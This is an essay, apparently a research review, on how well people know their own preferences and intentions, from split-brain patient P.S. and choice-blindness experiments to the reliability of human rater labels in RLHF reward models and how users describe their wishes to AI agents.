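People don't construct all their preferences on the spot. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference change through choice*, give the example of a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard in which an inquisitor offers heretics "Cake or Death?" Construction is least plausible when the options are familiar, the consequences matter to the person, and they have made the same kind of choice many times.

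There is some evidence that familiarity matters. In the poster study, giving reasons reduced satisfaction mainly among students who had taken few art courses, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. Wilson and colleagues also expected people to be fairly safe when explaining why they like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons and most of them are probably the real ones. Strandberg and colleagues cite research in which people's party affiliation stayed the same for almost four decades. In the Swedish election study, about half of the people unaffected by the false total said they had ignored it because of their ideology or past votes.

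General interest in a subject seems to offer less protection. Swedes who described themselves as politically engaged, or as certain of their political views, were no better than others at noticing altered answers. Confidence in the particular answer did help in Strandberg's experiments. On a 100-point scale, people's average confidence was 70 and 77 in the two experiments for the answers they corrected, and 56 and 58 for those they did not. A traveller who has taken a dozen 6 a.m. flights and hated them all is therefore likely to give the same answer however the agent asks, while one who is just keen on travel may not.

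## Whether people know what they intend to do

When the Lisbon traveller asks for a cheap flight, they are saying what they intend to do, or what they want someone to do for them, rather than explaining a past choice or saying which of two things they prefer. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own plans, and an experiment like theirs could hardly have shown otherwise. The most striking evidence that people can be wrong about what they are trying to do comes from neurology.

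### What P.S. said he was doing

The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves, or hemispheres, of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. The right hemisphere receives what a person sees to the left of the point they are looking at, and the left hemisphere receives what they see to the right. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak. If a researcher flashes a picture on the left after the operation, it reaches only the right hemisphere, which can act on it but can't talk about it.

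*A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) described P.S., a boy who had the operation in January 1976. His right hemisphere was unusually good with language. He couldn't name a word flashed on the left, but he could answer a question about it by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. The experimenter put questions to the right hemisphere alone by reading them aloud with the key word missing ("what *blank* would you pick?") and flashing that word ("job") on the left.

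In the best-known test, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed P.S. two pictures at once, a bird's foot on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures in front of him. His right hand chose a chicken, which matched the foot, and his left hand chose a shovel, which matched the snow. They then asked him aloud why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. The table includes his answer, as Gazzaniga retold it in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), and two other exchanges.

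| What reached only the right hemisphere | What P.S. did | What P.S. said |
|---|---|---|
| A snowy scene | Pointed to a shovel with his left hand | The shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed |
| The words "stand up" | Stood up | "Oh, I needed to stretch" |
| The word "job", in a question about what he would pick | Spelled "automobile race" | "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess" (when asked aloud soon afterwards) |

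Gazzaniga recalled in Miller and Kingstone (2011) that researchers had been studying split-brain patients for years before anyone thought to ask them why they had done something. He and LeDoux came to call the left hemisphere's readiness to explain "the interpreter". *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes P.S.'s remark about stretching as pure confabulation. According to the original explanation, P.S. noticed his body doing something he hadn't started, found the mismatch uncomfortable, and relieved the discomfort by finding a reason for the action.

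This error goes further than the stocking shoppers' error. A shopper who took the right-most pair meant to take it, even if she then gave the knit as her reason. P.S. said he stood up to stretch, but as far as anyone can tell, that purpose played no part in his standing up.

An observer could have made the same kind of mistake about another patient. When Gazzaniga flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, the patient drew a bow and arrow, and it looked as though he had combined the words into a single plan. But when the researchers flashed "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky over a comb-like scraper instead of a tall building. One hemisphere had controlled the hand for the first half of the drawing and the other for the second, so there had probably never been a plan to draw a bow and arrow.

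P.S.'s answers are limited as evidence about intentions because he gave them after he had acted. Nobody asked him, before he got up, what he was about to do. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga also warned that his brain was a special case, which could show what is possible but not what is normal.

### One mind or two

Recent research has made it harder to assume the usual account of this story, in which one mind acted and another, which knew nothing about it, made up an excuse. In the joint review *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), who hold different views of the evidence, agreed that cutting the corpus callosum divides perception much more than action. Most patients can't say whether a shape on the left matches one on the right, but they can report that something has appeared, and where, anywhere in their field of view, using either hand or speech. When early patients said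 they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't tell what was there.

One patient matched pictures to each other better when they appeared on the left, and pictures to words better when they appeared on the right. It made no difference which hand the patient used, or whether the patient spoke, although it should have if each hemisphere had been answering for itself. *Visual integration across fixation*, a 2023 study of a patient called DDC, found that automatic comparisons between the two sides seemed divided, but deliberate ones seemed unified.

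This could happen without a corpus callosum in several ways. Deeper connections survive the operation, each hemisphere has some control over both arms, and over the years patients may learn to pass information between the hemispheres through tiny movements of the eyes or face. The outcome also depends on how much the surgeon cuts. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, by Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, describes a patient who kept a small part of the back of the corpus callosum and did as well on the tests as people who had never had surgery. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports that one centimetre of intact fibres can be enough. Patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut, as P.S.'s was, did show the classic separation.

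De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't yet show whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two. They suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to signal the choice by imagining the activity assigned to it. Researchers would then use a brain scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the patient has two independent minds, the two readings should match only about a quarter of the time.

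P.S.'s explanation about the chicken shed was wrong whether he had two minds or one, but its significance depends on which he had. If he had two, the one that spoke had no intention of its own to report. It was explaining another mind's action, so its mistakes are weak evidence about how well people know their own intentions. If he had one mind with poorly connected information, he chose the shovel because of the snow and was wrong about why. The newer picture therefore makes his case less strange but, if anything, more relevant to everyone else.

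### An urge to move and the moment of deciding

Desmurget and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, studied intentions more directly by applying small electric currents to the brains of patients who were awake during surgery. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients said they wanted to move a hand, an arm or a foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. When the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients' limbs and mouths did move, but the patients firmly denied that they had moved.

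These people were therefore wrong both when they thought they had moved and when they thought they hadn't, even though they were best placed to know. But they may have been right about wanting to move. If an electric current makes someone say "I want to move my hand", that person may well want to move it, and then the report is true even though its cause is odd. An urge is also less than an intention, since someone can feel an urge to cough during a concert and intend not to.

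The evidence comes from very few patients, all with brain tumours. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one patient's tumour was close to the stimulation site and could have caused the surrounding brain to reorganise. In that paper's own experiments, stimulating a parietal area from outside the skull produced no feeling of movement. This only weakly challenges Desmurget's result, because the experiments mostly targeted a different spot, used half-second bursts instead of four-second ones, and tested for a feeling of movement rather than the wish to move.

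Other researchers have asked when people decide to act. The physiologist Benjamin Libet made one method famous in the 1980s. People watch a fast clock, make a simple movement whenever they like, and then say where the clock stood when they first meant to move. In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, Banks and Isham (2009) played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button, to make the press seem later than it was. People said they had decided later when the beep came later.

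The beep came after the decision, so it can't have changed when the decision happened, only people's estimates of when it happened. They must have based those estimates partly on when they seemed to have acted. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes another experiment with a similar implication. Lau and colleagues used a magnetic pulse to disturb a brain area involved in preparing movements, and found that even a pulse 200 milliseconds after the movement made people judge that their intention had come earlier.

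These errors are small. In *A HTML5 open source tool to conduct studies based on Libet's clock paradigm*, delaying the feedback by half a second shifted people's estimates by an average of 37 milliseconds, although they were estimating when they had pressed a key, not when they had decided to. The estimates also have some basis in brain activity. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) report in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* that activity in the motor cortex coincides with the moment when the intention seems to begin. People can know what they decided and still be slightly wrong about when. Nobody in Banks and Isham's experiment was wrong about having decided to press the button.

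### Plans that have to last until Friday

These findings provide little evidence about plans such as "I want this booked by Friday", which no one has produced by stimulating the brain with an electrode. An intention to press a button lasts less than a second and ends in a finger movement, whereas a plan lasts for days, persists when the person isn't thinking about it, and affects other plans, such as when to ask for time off.

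Psychologists study plans by asking people what they intend to do and checking later whether they did it. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 studies of exercise, with 47,548 participants, and found a correlation of 0.41 between what people intended and what they did. This means differences in intention accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in exercise. Paschal Sheeran found that about 47% of people who intend to do something don't do it, according to *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong*.

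A correlation between intention and behaviour can't show that one caused the other, because people who already exercise, for example, are more likely both to plan to exercise and to do it. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. Assuming normal distributions, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of untreated people, but exceeded only about 64% of them in behaviour. Intentions do affect behaviour, but by much less than people's statements would suggest.

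People can fail to do what they intended and still have known what they intended. A man who means to go running on Friday but stays in bed may have known his intention perfectly well on Thursday, then forgotten it, found it was raining, or changed his mind. The gap between intention and behaviour shows that people are poor at carrying out their plans, and poor at predicting their own behaviour if they treat their intentions as forecasts, but it doesn't show how many of them misdescribed their plans.

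Some of the details suggest that much of the problem lies in carrying out the plan. Yang and colleagues found that intentions led to exercise partly through planning when to do it and what to do if something got in the way. People who hand a task to an assistant no longer have to remember it or make themselves do it, so that source of failure matters less. The strength of the intention also matters. Conner and Norman (2022) report in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* that strong intentions are more stable over time, harder for others to change, and better predictors of what people do. A weak intention may be real when someone reports it on Monday but gone by Wednesday, which is a problem for anyone still acting on it.

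### Carruthers: reading one's own mind

Philosophers disagree about what people are doing when they say what they intend. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others*, Peter Carruthers (2011) proposes that people use a single faculty to understand their own beliefs, wants and decisions as well as other people's. On this view, the faculty interprets what a person can sense and never has direct access to a decision. In one's own case, the evidence includes mental pictures and inner speech as well as one's behaviour and surroundings. This interpretation is quick and goes unnoticed, so it feels like simply knowing.

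Suppose the traveller thinks the words "Right, the noon flight." In an earlier article, *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2007), Carruthers argued that this thought can't be the decision, although most people would say that it is and that the traveller is aware of it. A decision settles what to do, without any further reasoning about whether to do it. The thought leads to a booking only if the traveller also takes it as a commitment and wants to keep commitments. Those further steps happen outside the traveller's awareness, so the traveller is aware of the thought but not of whatever settles the matter.

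The argument depends on a strict idea of what a decision is. A judge's ruling also needs clerks and bailiffs to carry it out, but most people would still say that the judge decided the case. If a decision can rely on other processes to take effect, then perhaps the conscious thought can be a decision.

Carruthers doesn't rely only on that argument. In replies to critics (2011), he describes his case as an inference to the best explanation, to be judged by how well rival theories fit all the evidence. He limits his claim to almost all of people's knowledge of their own attitudes. Rimkevičius (2020) explains in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* that Carruthers claims his theory makes new predictions as well as accounting for old results.

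The theory predicts cases like P.S. He sees himself stand up, sees no sign of a command, and concludes that he wanted to stretch. His explanation is wrong because he lacked some of the evidence, and he doesn't notice that he inferred it. Banks and Isham's result with the beep also fits the theory, since people seem to infer when they decided from when they acted.

The obvious reply is that P.S. had to interpret himself because the normal route to self-knowledge was cut. Similarly, people sometimes mistake an imagined event for a remembered one, but nobody concludes that all memory is imagination. Carruthers can answer that if interpretation feels exactly like direct knowledge, people shouldn't trust their feeling that they know their own minds directly. That is a good reason to disregard the feeling, but not to conclude that people know their own minds only by interpretation.

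### Anscombe and Moran: making up one's mind

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe says that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. People can usually say how their legs are arranged without looking, and similarly, someone writing a letter doesn't have to watch their hand to know what they are doing. Anscombe thought that people who look for an inner source of evidence have misunderstood the question.

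Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, one that asks for a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the person says he wasn't aware of doing something, or that it was involuntary. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a man moving his arm up and down to pump water, in order to replenish the supply of a house. The same action can have many descriptions, and he may know it under only some of them. He knows he is pumping water, but he may not know that he is wearing out the pump.

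Her best-known illustration is a man going round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the man bought. A statement of intention is like the shopping list. The people who intended to exercise and didn't are therefore not counterexamples to her view, because failing to carry out a plan doesn't make the plan false.

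Newstead (2009) defends the idea of such knowledge in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, but notes that many philosophers have found it confused or false. Anscombe blamed the resistance on what she called an "incorrigibly contemplative conception of knowledge", a phrase that Hubbs takes as a starting point in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands*. On that conception, knowing something always means finding out about a fact that was there already. But when the traveller decides on the noon flight, the decision makes it true that they intend to take it, so there is no earlier fact to find out about.

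Richard Moran (2001) developed this thought in *Authority and Estrangement*. If someone asks the traveller "Do you intend to take the noon flight?", the traveller thinks about the flights, the fare and the early start, rather than searching their mind for an intention. Once they have decided whether to take it, they can say what they intend. An observer can't answer this way, however much they know about the traveller, because thinking about the merits of the flight won't settle what someone else will do.

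People can know their intentions and still be wrong about the causes, because making a decision settles what they will do but not what led them to decide that way. A traveller might choose the noon flight because it was at the top of the screen, be completely unaware of that influence, and still know that they are taking the noon flight. People may well use general theories about plausible causes to explain their choices, but they don't need such a theory to say what they have decided.

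Anscombe's account can't dismiss every mistake about why people act. The man at the pump knows what he is pumping for as well as that he is pumping, and on her account that purpose is part of what he intends. If people regularly invented their purposes afterwards, as P.S. did, her account would be hard to defend. It therefore matters when the person forms the purpose. Someone who has just decided to stretch and says "I'm getting up to stretch" is stating part of a decision, while someone who finds himself on his feet and says "I needed to stretch" is guessing about the past, even though the words are similar. Most of the experiments in which people get their reasons wrong ask for the second kind of answer.

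The stimulation studies are also weak evidence against the view that people know what they intend to do. When a current in the premotor cortex moves a patient's arm, the patient hasn't decided to move it, so there is no decision for them to know about. A patient who suddenly wants to move notices the urge as they would an itch, and still has to decide what to do about it.

Some evidence fits both accounts equally well. The Swedish voters who saw a false total of their own policy answers moved their voting intentions towards it. Carruthers could say that they interpreted new evidence about themselves. Moran could say that they reconsidered how to vote after being led to think that one coalition's policies were better.

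### When nobody has quite decided

Moran's account works best for a person who has thought about a question, answered it and will act on the answer, but people are often not in that position.

A woman sincerely says she intends to leave her job, having thought about it and concluded that she should. Yet she never applies for another one, and she feels relieved each time a deadline passes. Her friends think she has no intention of leaving, and they may be right. Moran accepts that people can have attitudes they don't acknowledge. He discusses a patient who becomes convinced in therapy that she resents somebody, because the evidence points that way, although she finds nothing to resent when she thinks about the person. He treats this as a kind of estrangement from oneself, and so as a departure from the ordinary case. But the woman with the job can't tell by introspection that her case isn't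 ordinary. Carruthers can explain her case more easily. On his view, she and her friends are both interpreting her, but she relies on what she says and thinks, which is weaker evidence than what she does.

Conflicting aims also make it hard for people to know what they intend. P.S. spelled out one career and named another, and the question of which one "he" intended may have no answer. On one day, his right hemisphere rated a list of words much more negatively than his left, and he was hard to manage. About a month later, the two hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 of the 16 words on a different list, and he was calm. Two sessions with one boy can't show that the disagreement upset him. People with undivided brains also have conflicting wishes. A traveller may want to spend as little as possible and to arrive rested. Until the traveller decides between these wishes, there is no intention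 to be known, and a traveller who says "I want a cheap flight" is sincerely reporting only one of them.

Some plans leave details undecided. "Booked by Friday" could mean before Friday begins or before it ends, and the traveller may never have considered which. If someone asks, they will probably decide on the spot and say "by Thursday night". Moran's account explains why this answer can be trusted as a statement of what they now want. But if they add "that's what I meant all along", they are making a claim about the past, which may be false and which Moran's account does not support. The account also assumes that the person could think clearly when they answered, and an awkward question can lead them to decide based on whatever is easiest to put into words.

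Plans for later raise a further problem for Anscombe, who was mostly concerned with actions already under way. A review of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the question of how her account applies to somebody who says "I'm going to buy some shoes" but hasn't set out. One option is that the person is already engaged in buying them. Another is that the intention is a state the person is in, which is what the account was supposed to avoid. If it is a state, then someone who decided on Monday has to remember the decision on Thursday or make it again, and memory can be wrong.

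### What gives "this is what I want done" its authority

On Carruthers's view, a person who says "this is what I want done" will usually be right, because they have heard their own inner speech and remember more of their past than anyone else does. But their authority rests only on this evidence, and someone else could in principle have better evidence. A wife who has watched her husband come home miserable from four camping holidays may know better than he does whether he wants a fifth.

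On Moran's view, the husband has another kind of authority, because it is up to him whether he goes. If he thinks it over and says he is going camping, his wife may correctly believe that he will hate it or that he will cancel. But she can't correct him about what he has decided in the way she could correct him about the date. If she cancels the campsite because she knows what he "really" wants, she is making the decision for him, not correcting an error in his report.

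This second kind of authority is strong, but it covers only what the person has decided. It doesn't extend to what caused the decision, whether they will stick to it, or whether they will like the result. A person who hasn't made up their mind doesn't have this authority.

Carruthers could accept most of this in practice. A person's right to decide about their own holiday doesn't depend on whether they know their own mind by interpretation, which is a question for psychology. A waiter brings soup to a customer who ordered it, even if he suspects that she would rather have had the salad. The order has force because it was hers to give, even if she worked out what she wanted by listening to herself say it. An instruction to an AI system is similar in this respect. But the waiter can't use the order to check whether she wanted soup.

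## Raters who justify AI answers they did not prefer

AI developers routinely use people's choices as evidence of what people want. To train a chatbot, they show paid raters a user's message with two possible answers and ask which is better. They use thousands of these choices, called labels, to build a reward model, a second program that scores any answer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

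*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes the usual reward model. The model uses the same kind of formula that Morris and colleagues fitted to choices between homes, with an answer's score in place of a home's value and the consistency term β fixed at 1. The bigger the gap between two scores, the more often raters should pick the higher-scoring answer. If 80% of raters would pick answer A over answer B, the best-fitting scores differ by about 1.39.

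Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, write that RLHF assumes that raters have a preference between the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the truth when raters disagree. Developers usually collect only the label, so they don't need to assume that raters know why they prefer an answer. Raters also judge answers to other people's questions, so their labels are at best indirect evidence of what the chatbot's users want.

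### Fifty raters and 200 swaps

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the choice blindness trick on people who rate AI answers. Fifty raters, recruited through the website Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. After ten of the choices, a new page showed only one of the two answers, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked the rater to justify the choice. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer the rater had turned down.

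Raters pointed out the mistake in only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Thirty-nine of the 50 raters objected to none of their four swaps. The other 11 made all 18 objections but did not object to their remaining 26 swaps. Nine of the 39 described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so 20 raters, or 40%, showed some awareness of them.

One rater chose an answer explaining that people associated the planet Venus, the bright "morning star", with Lucifer. The next page showed the answer the rater had rejected, which said that Lucifer was a planet. The rater praised this rejected answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

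Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they described.

| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the answer the rater had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Language models did most of the sorting, and people then checked it manually. The 42 justifications in the third row are the clearest cases of confabulation, far fewer than the 182 undetected swaps. Vague comments such as "Good response. I like it" could have been true of both answers.

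The 69 justifications in the second row are the most surprising, because these raters praised things that weren't on the page. One praised how well the answer explained what Columbus wanted to do, which only the chosen answer had covered. Wu calls this implicit detection. A simpler explanation is that these raters had just read both answers, assumed the page was showing the one they had picked, and didn't read it again. If so, they failed to notice the swap but hadn't forgotten their choice, and the reason they gave may have been the real one.

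In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared answers from the same dataset with all the text blurred except where they pointed the mouse. They disproportionately skipped the later parts, even though they were reading the answers for the first time and had been told to read carefully. Raters would have even less reason to reread an answer they thought they had already chosen.

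### The label came before the swap

The order of events limits what the experiment can show about training. According to Wu's appendix, the rater chose first and the justification page appeared after a 0.8-second transition, so the swap couldn't have affected the choice. A developer using these 50 raters would have had the labels the raters intended to give, whatever they wrote on the next page.

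The experiment shows that a rater's justification can be poor evidence of why they chose an answer. This matters to anyone who collects written reasons alongside labels, but Wu acknowledges that standard rating work involves only the label. Professional rating software also often keeps both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice.

Wu says that some raters may have noticed the swaps without saying so, as happened in other choice blindness experiments, but thinks this doesn't matter because a rater who keeps quiet produces "the same corrupted training signal". In this experiment, however, keeping quiet didn't corrupt anything, because the raters had already made their original choices. Whether they noticed also matters because a rater who blames a misclick still knows which answer they preferred. Paid raters may also have been reluctant to object because the job required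 an approval rating of at least 95%.

A weaker reason to doubt the labels is that raters who accept the rejected answer as readily as the chosen one may have seen little difference between the two, and might have chosen differently on another day. Wu's raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have produced about 50%. This low agreement doesn't show that individual raters would change their minds, because two people can disagree when each has a firm preference.

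The experiments with faces showed that accepting a swap can also change what people choose later. This would be a problem if something in ordinary rating work misled people about their earlier choices, but nobody has shown that anything does.

### How many wrong labels it takes

To find out how much damage wrong labels would do, Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels in a training set of 160,800 comparisons. Wu trained reward models on versions with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels reversed at random. One type of model had 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the other had 2 billion.

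Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in a separate set of comparisons. Wu estimated that reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this gap in the smaller model, while the larger model required 32.6%. Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, hardly changed at those levels, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the weaker signal.

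An example shows why the two measures diverge. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A, and someone reverses a random 20% of the labels. Then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the labels favor A. A reward model that fits these labels will still score A higher, but by a smaller margin. The last column of the table gives the actual fall in accuracy for Wu's smaller model.

| Labels reversed | Labels favouring A | Gap between the scores | Wu's fall in accuracy |
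|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Shen and colleagues had already found this pattern in four datasets. Reversed labels made their reward models less confident, but didn't make them score the wrong answers higher than the right ones.

Whether a smaller gap matters depends on how developers use the scores. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a model trained on the unaltered labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random answer. With half of them reversed, the picks did not improve at all, because such labels contain no information about which answer people prefer. More worryingly, even the reward model trained on those labels gave its own picks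 higher scores the more answers it had to choose from.

Raters' real mistakes probably aren't random, since people are presumably most likely to waver over close pairs. Wu found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest gap between the two answers did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest gap. Random reversals may therefore understate the harm from real mistakes.

Wu suggests that larger reward models, like those developers use, may tolerate more wrong labels, but the evidence is mixed. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in the same dataset, a model with 350 million parameters kept 89% of its best accuracy, while one with 7 billion kept 79%. A version of the larger model that had already been trained as a chatbot kept 93%.

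Researchers chose all these reversal rates, so they don't show how many real labels are wrong. The 91% figure is the share of swaps that raters missed, not an estimate of the share of real labels that are wrong. If 91% of real labels were reversed, reward models trained on them would give higher scores to the answers people dislike.

Wu does estimate that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong, based on the roughly 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If two people each give the wrong label with probability e, independently of each other, they agree with probability

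(1 − e)² + e².

For this to equal 63%, each rater would have to be wrong about 25% of the time. If some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, the error rate could be much lower.

### Ratings from people who may have no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether raters have any preference to report. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost unrelated. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, because people gave an opinion when they had none. Other raters may form a preference only when asked, or may misunderstand the task.

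In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes and 14 to be preferences formed on the spot. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, these figures can't show how common either is. The classification also depends on their view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the reply.

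They claim that removing inconsistent raters reversed, for 18.6% of prompts, the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Each prompt was a single request to an AI system, not a pair of answers.

To most readers, an inconsistent rater would be someone who gives the same prompt different ratings. But nobody in this dataset rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured something else. They grouped the prompts by theme and calculated, for each rater,

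inconsistency = variance of the ratings within a theme ÷ average variance of random sets of the same rater's ratings.

A low figure means someone gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of a stable preference, but it could also mean the person paid little attention to the differences between prompts.

Suppose four prompts about self-harm range from a request for warning signs to a request for methods. One rater gives them 80, 85, 80 and 85, while another gives them 10, 40, 70 and 95. If the two raters' scores vary equally across all prompts, the second will count as more inconsistent, even though that rater drew sensible distinctions. This problem is especially serious here because Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts with different degrees of harm.

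The same measure is also closely related to strictness. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and inconsistency correlated with average rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive. Another possibility is that some people judge by topic, giving a high rating to anything about self-harm, while others look at what the prompt asks for. The first group would seem both stricter and more consistent, so removing the second group would make the verdicts harsher even if its members held their views just as firmly.

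The 18.6% figure is doubtful. In a simulation described in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure probably comes from adding these together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, it overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

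Some verdicts would have changed no matter which raters were removed, because Li and colleagues had chosen mostly borderline prompts. A fairer test would compare the 17 changes with the number that occur when a random half of the raters is removed.

Ghafouri and colleagues have better evidence from three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's harm ratings for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing its automatic shutdown. Carelessness could explain some of these differences, but the researchers note that the dataset excluded people who had failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters judged clear-cut prompts sensibly. The prompts may not have been equivalent, however. On average,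 people rated the first reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the second, so they may have seen a real difference.

### Asking the same rater twice

Showing people the same two answers again, without reminding them what they chose, is the most direct way to test whether their labels are reliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test with ten people, who compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

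If these people had stable preferences and made independent mistakes, the formula for agreement between two people also applies to one person on two occasions. An agreement rate of 68% would then mean that each label had a 20% chance of being wrong. This is a rough estimate from very few people, and it may be too high, because someone who switched to saying that the answers were about the same hadn't reversed their preference. It also can't be compared directly with Wu's 16.3% and 32.6%, because Wu added reversals to labels that already contained mistakes. Still, unlike the swap experiment, it is evidence about the labels themselves.

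The wording of the question can affect labels too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the question could meaningfully shift the preferences people gave, although the effect varied with the task. Asking the same question twice wouldn't reveal this, because the wording could push people the same way both times. Researchers would also need to vary the wording at random.

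Repeated choices could also show whether missed swaps are related to unreliable labels. Researchers could have raters compare the same pairs in two sessions and swap some of their choices only after the second. If raters mostly missed swaps on pairs where their two choices had differed, a missed swap would be a sign of a weak preference. If they missed swaps just as often on pairs where they had chosen the same answer twice, missed swaps would reflect how people read the justification page more than how reliable their labels are.

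To test whether the unreliable labels affect training, developers could train one reward model on labels that raters had repeated and another on a random sample of the same size, then see which better predicts new choices. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the ratings in a $5,000 project would add about $250 to the cost.

Labels can mislead a developer even when each rater gives them consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters asked which answer is more helpful. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they are answering different questions, though both may choose consistently and sincerely.

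## What users tell an AI they want and what they choose

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions, and usually only have to say which is better. But someone who gives an AI agent a task has to describe what they want before seeing the result. If the result disappoints them, they may not have known what they wanted, or they may have known but failed to put it into words. For example, a traveller who asks for "a cheap flight" and ends up on one at 6 a.m. may have known they hated early mornings but not said so.

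*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the similar example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Ellis and Huang tested whether people guide an agent better by describing their preferences or by letting it see their past choices.

### Instructions and past choices

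The experiment used lotteries, which make it easy to vary one trade-off at a time. In each of 13 pairs, 267 American adults chose the lottery they would rather play. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Finally, they chose a lottery from each of 13 new pairs themselves. Their bonus could depend on an agent's choices, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

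Ellis and Huang then had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, predict each person's new choices.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two of the person's choices, both between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude had written from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
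| All 13 choices | 74% |

The agent did fairly well even with no information about a person, because people often choose alike and some lotteries were plainly better than the alternative. Instructions raised its accuracy by six percentage points, and the 13 choices raised it by nine. The difference is statistically significant but small, less than half a choice per person. Two choices from the harder pairs helped as much as the instructions did. The test also favored the choices, since the researchers were using them to predict more choices of the same kind.

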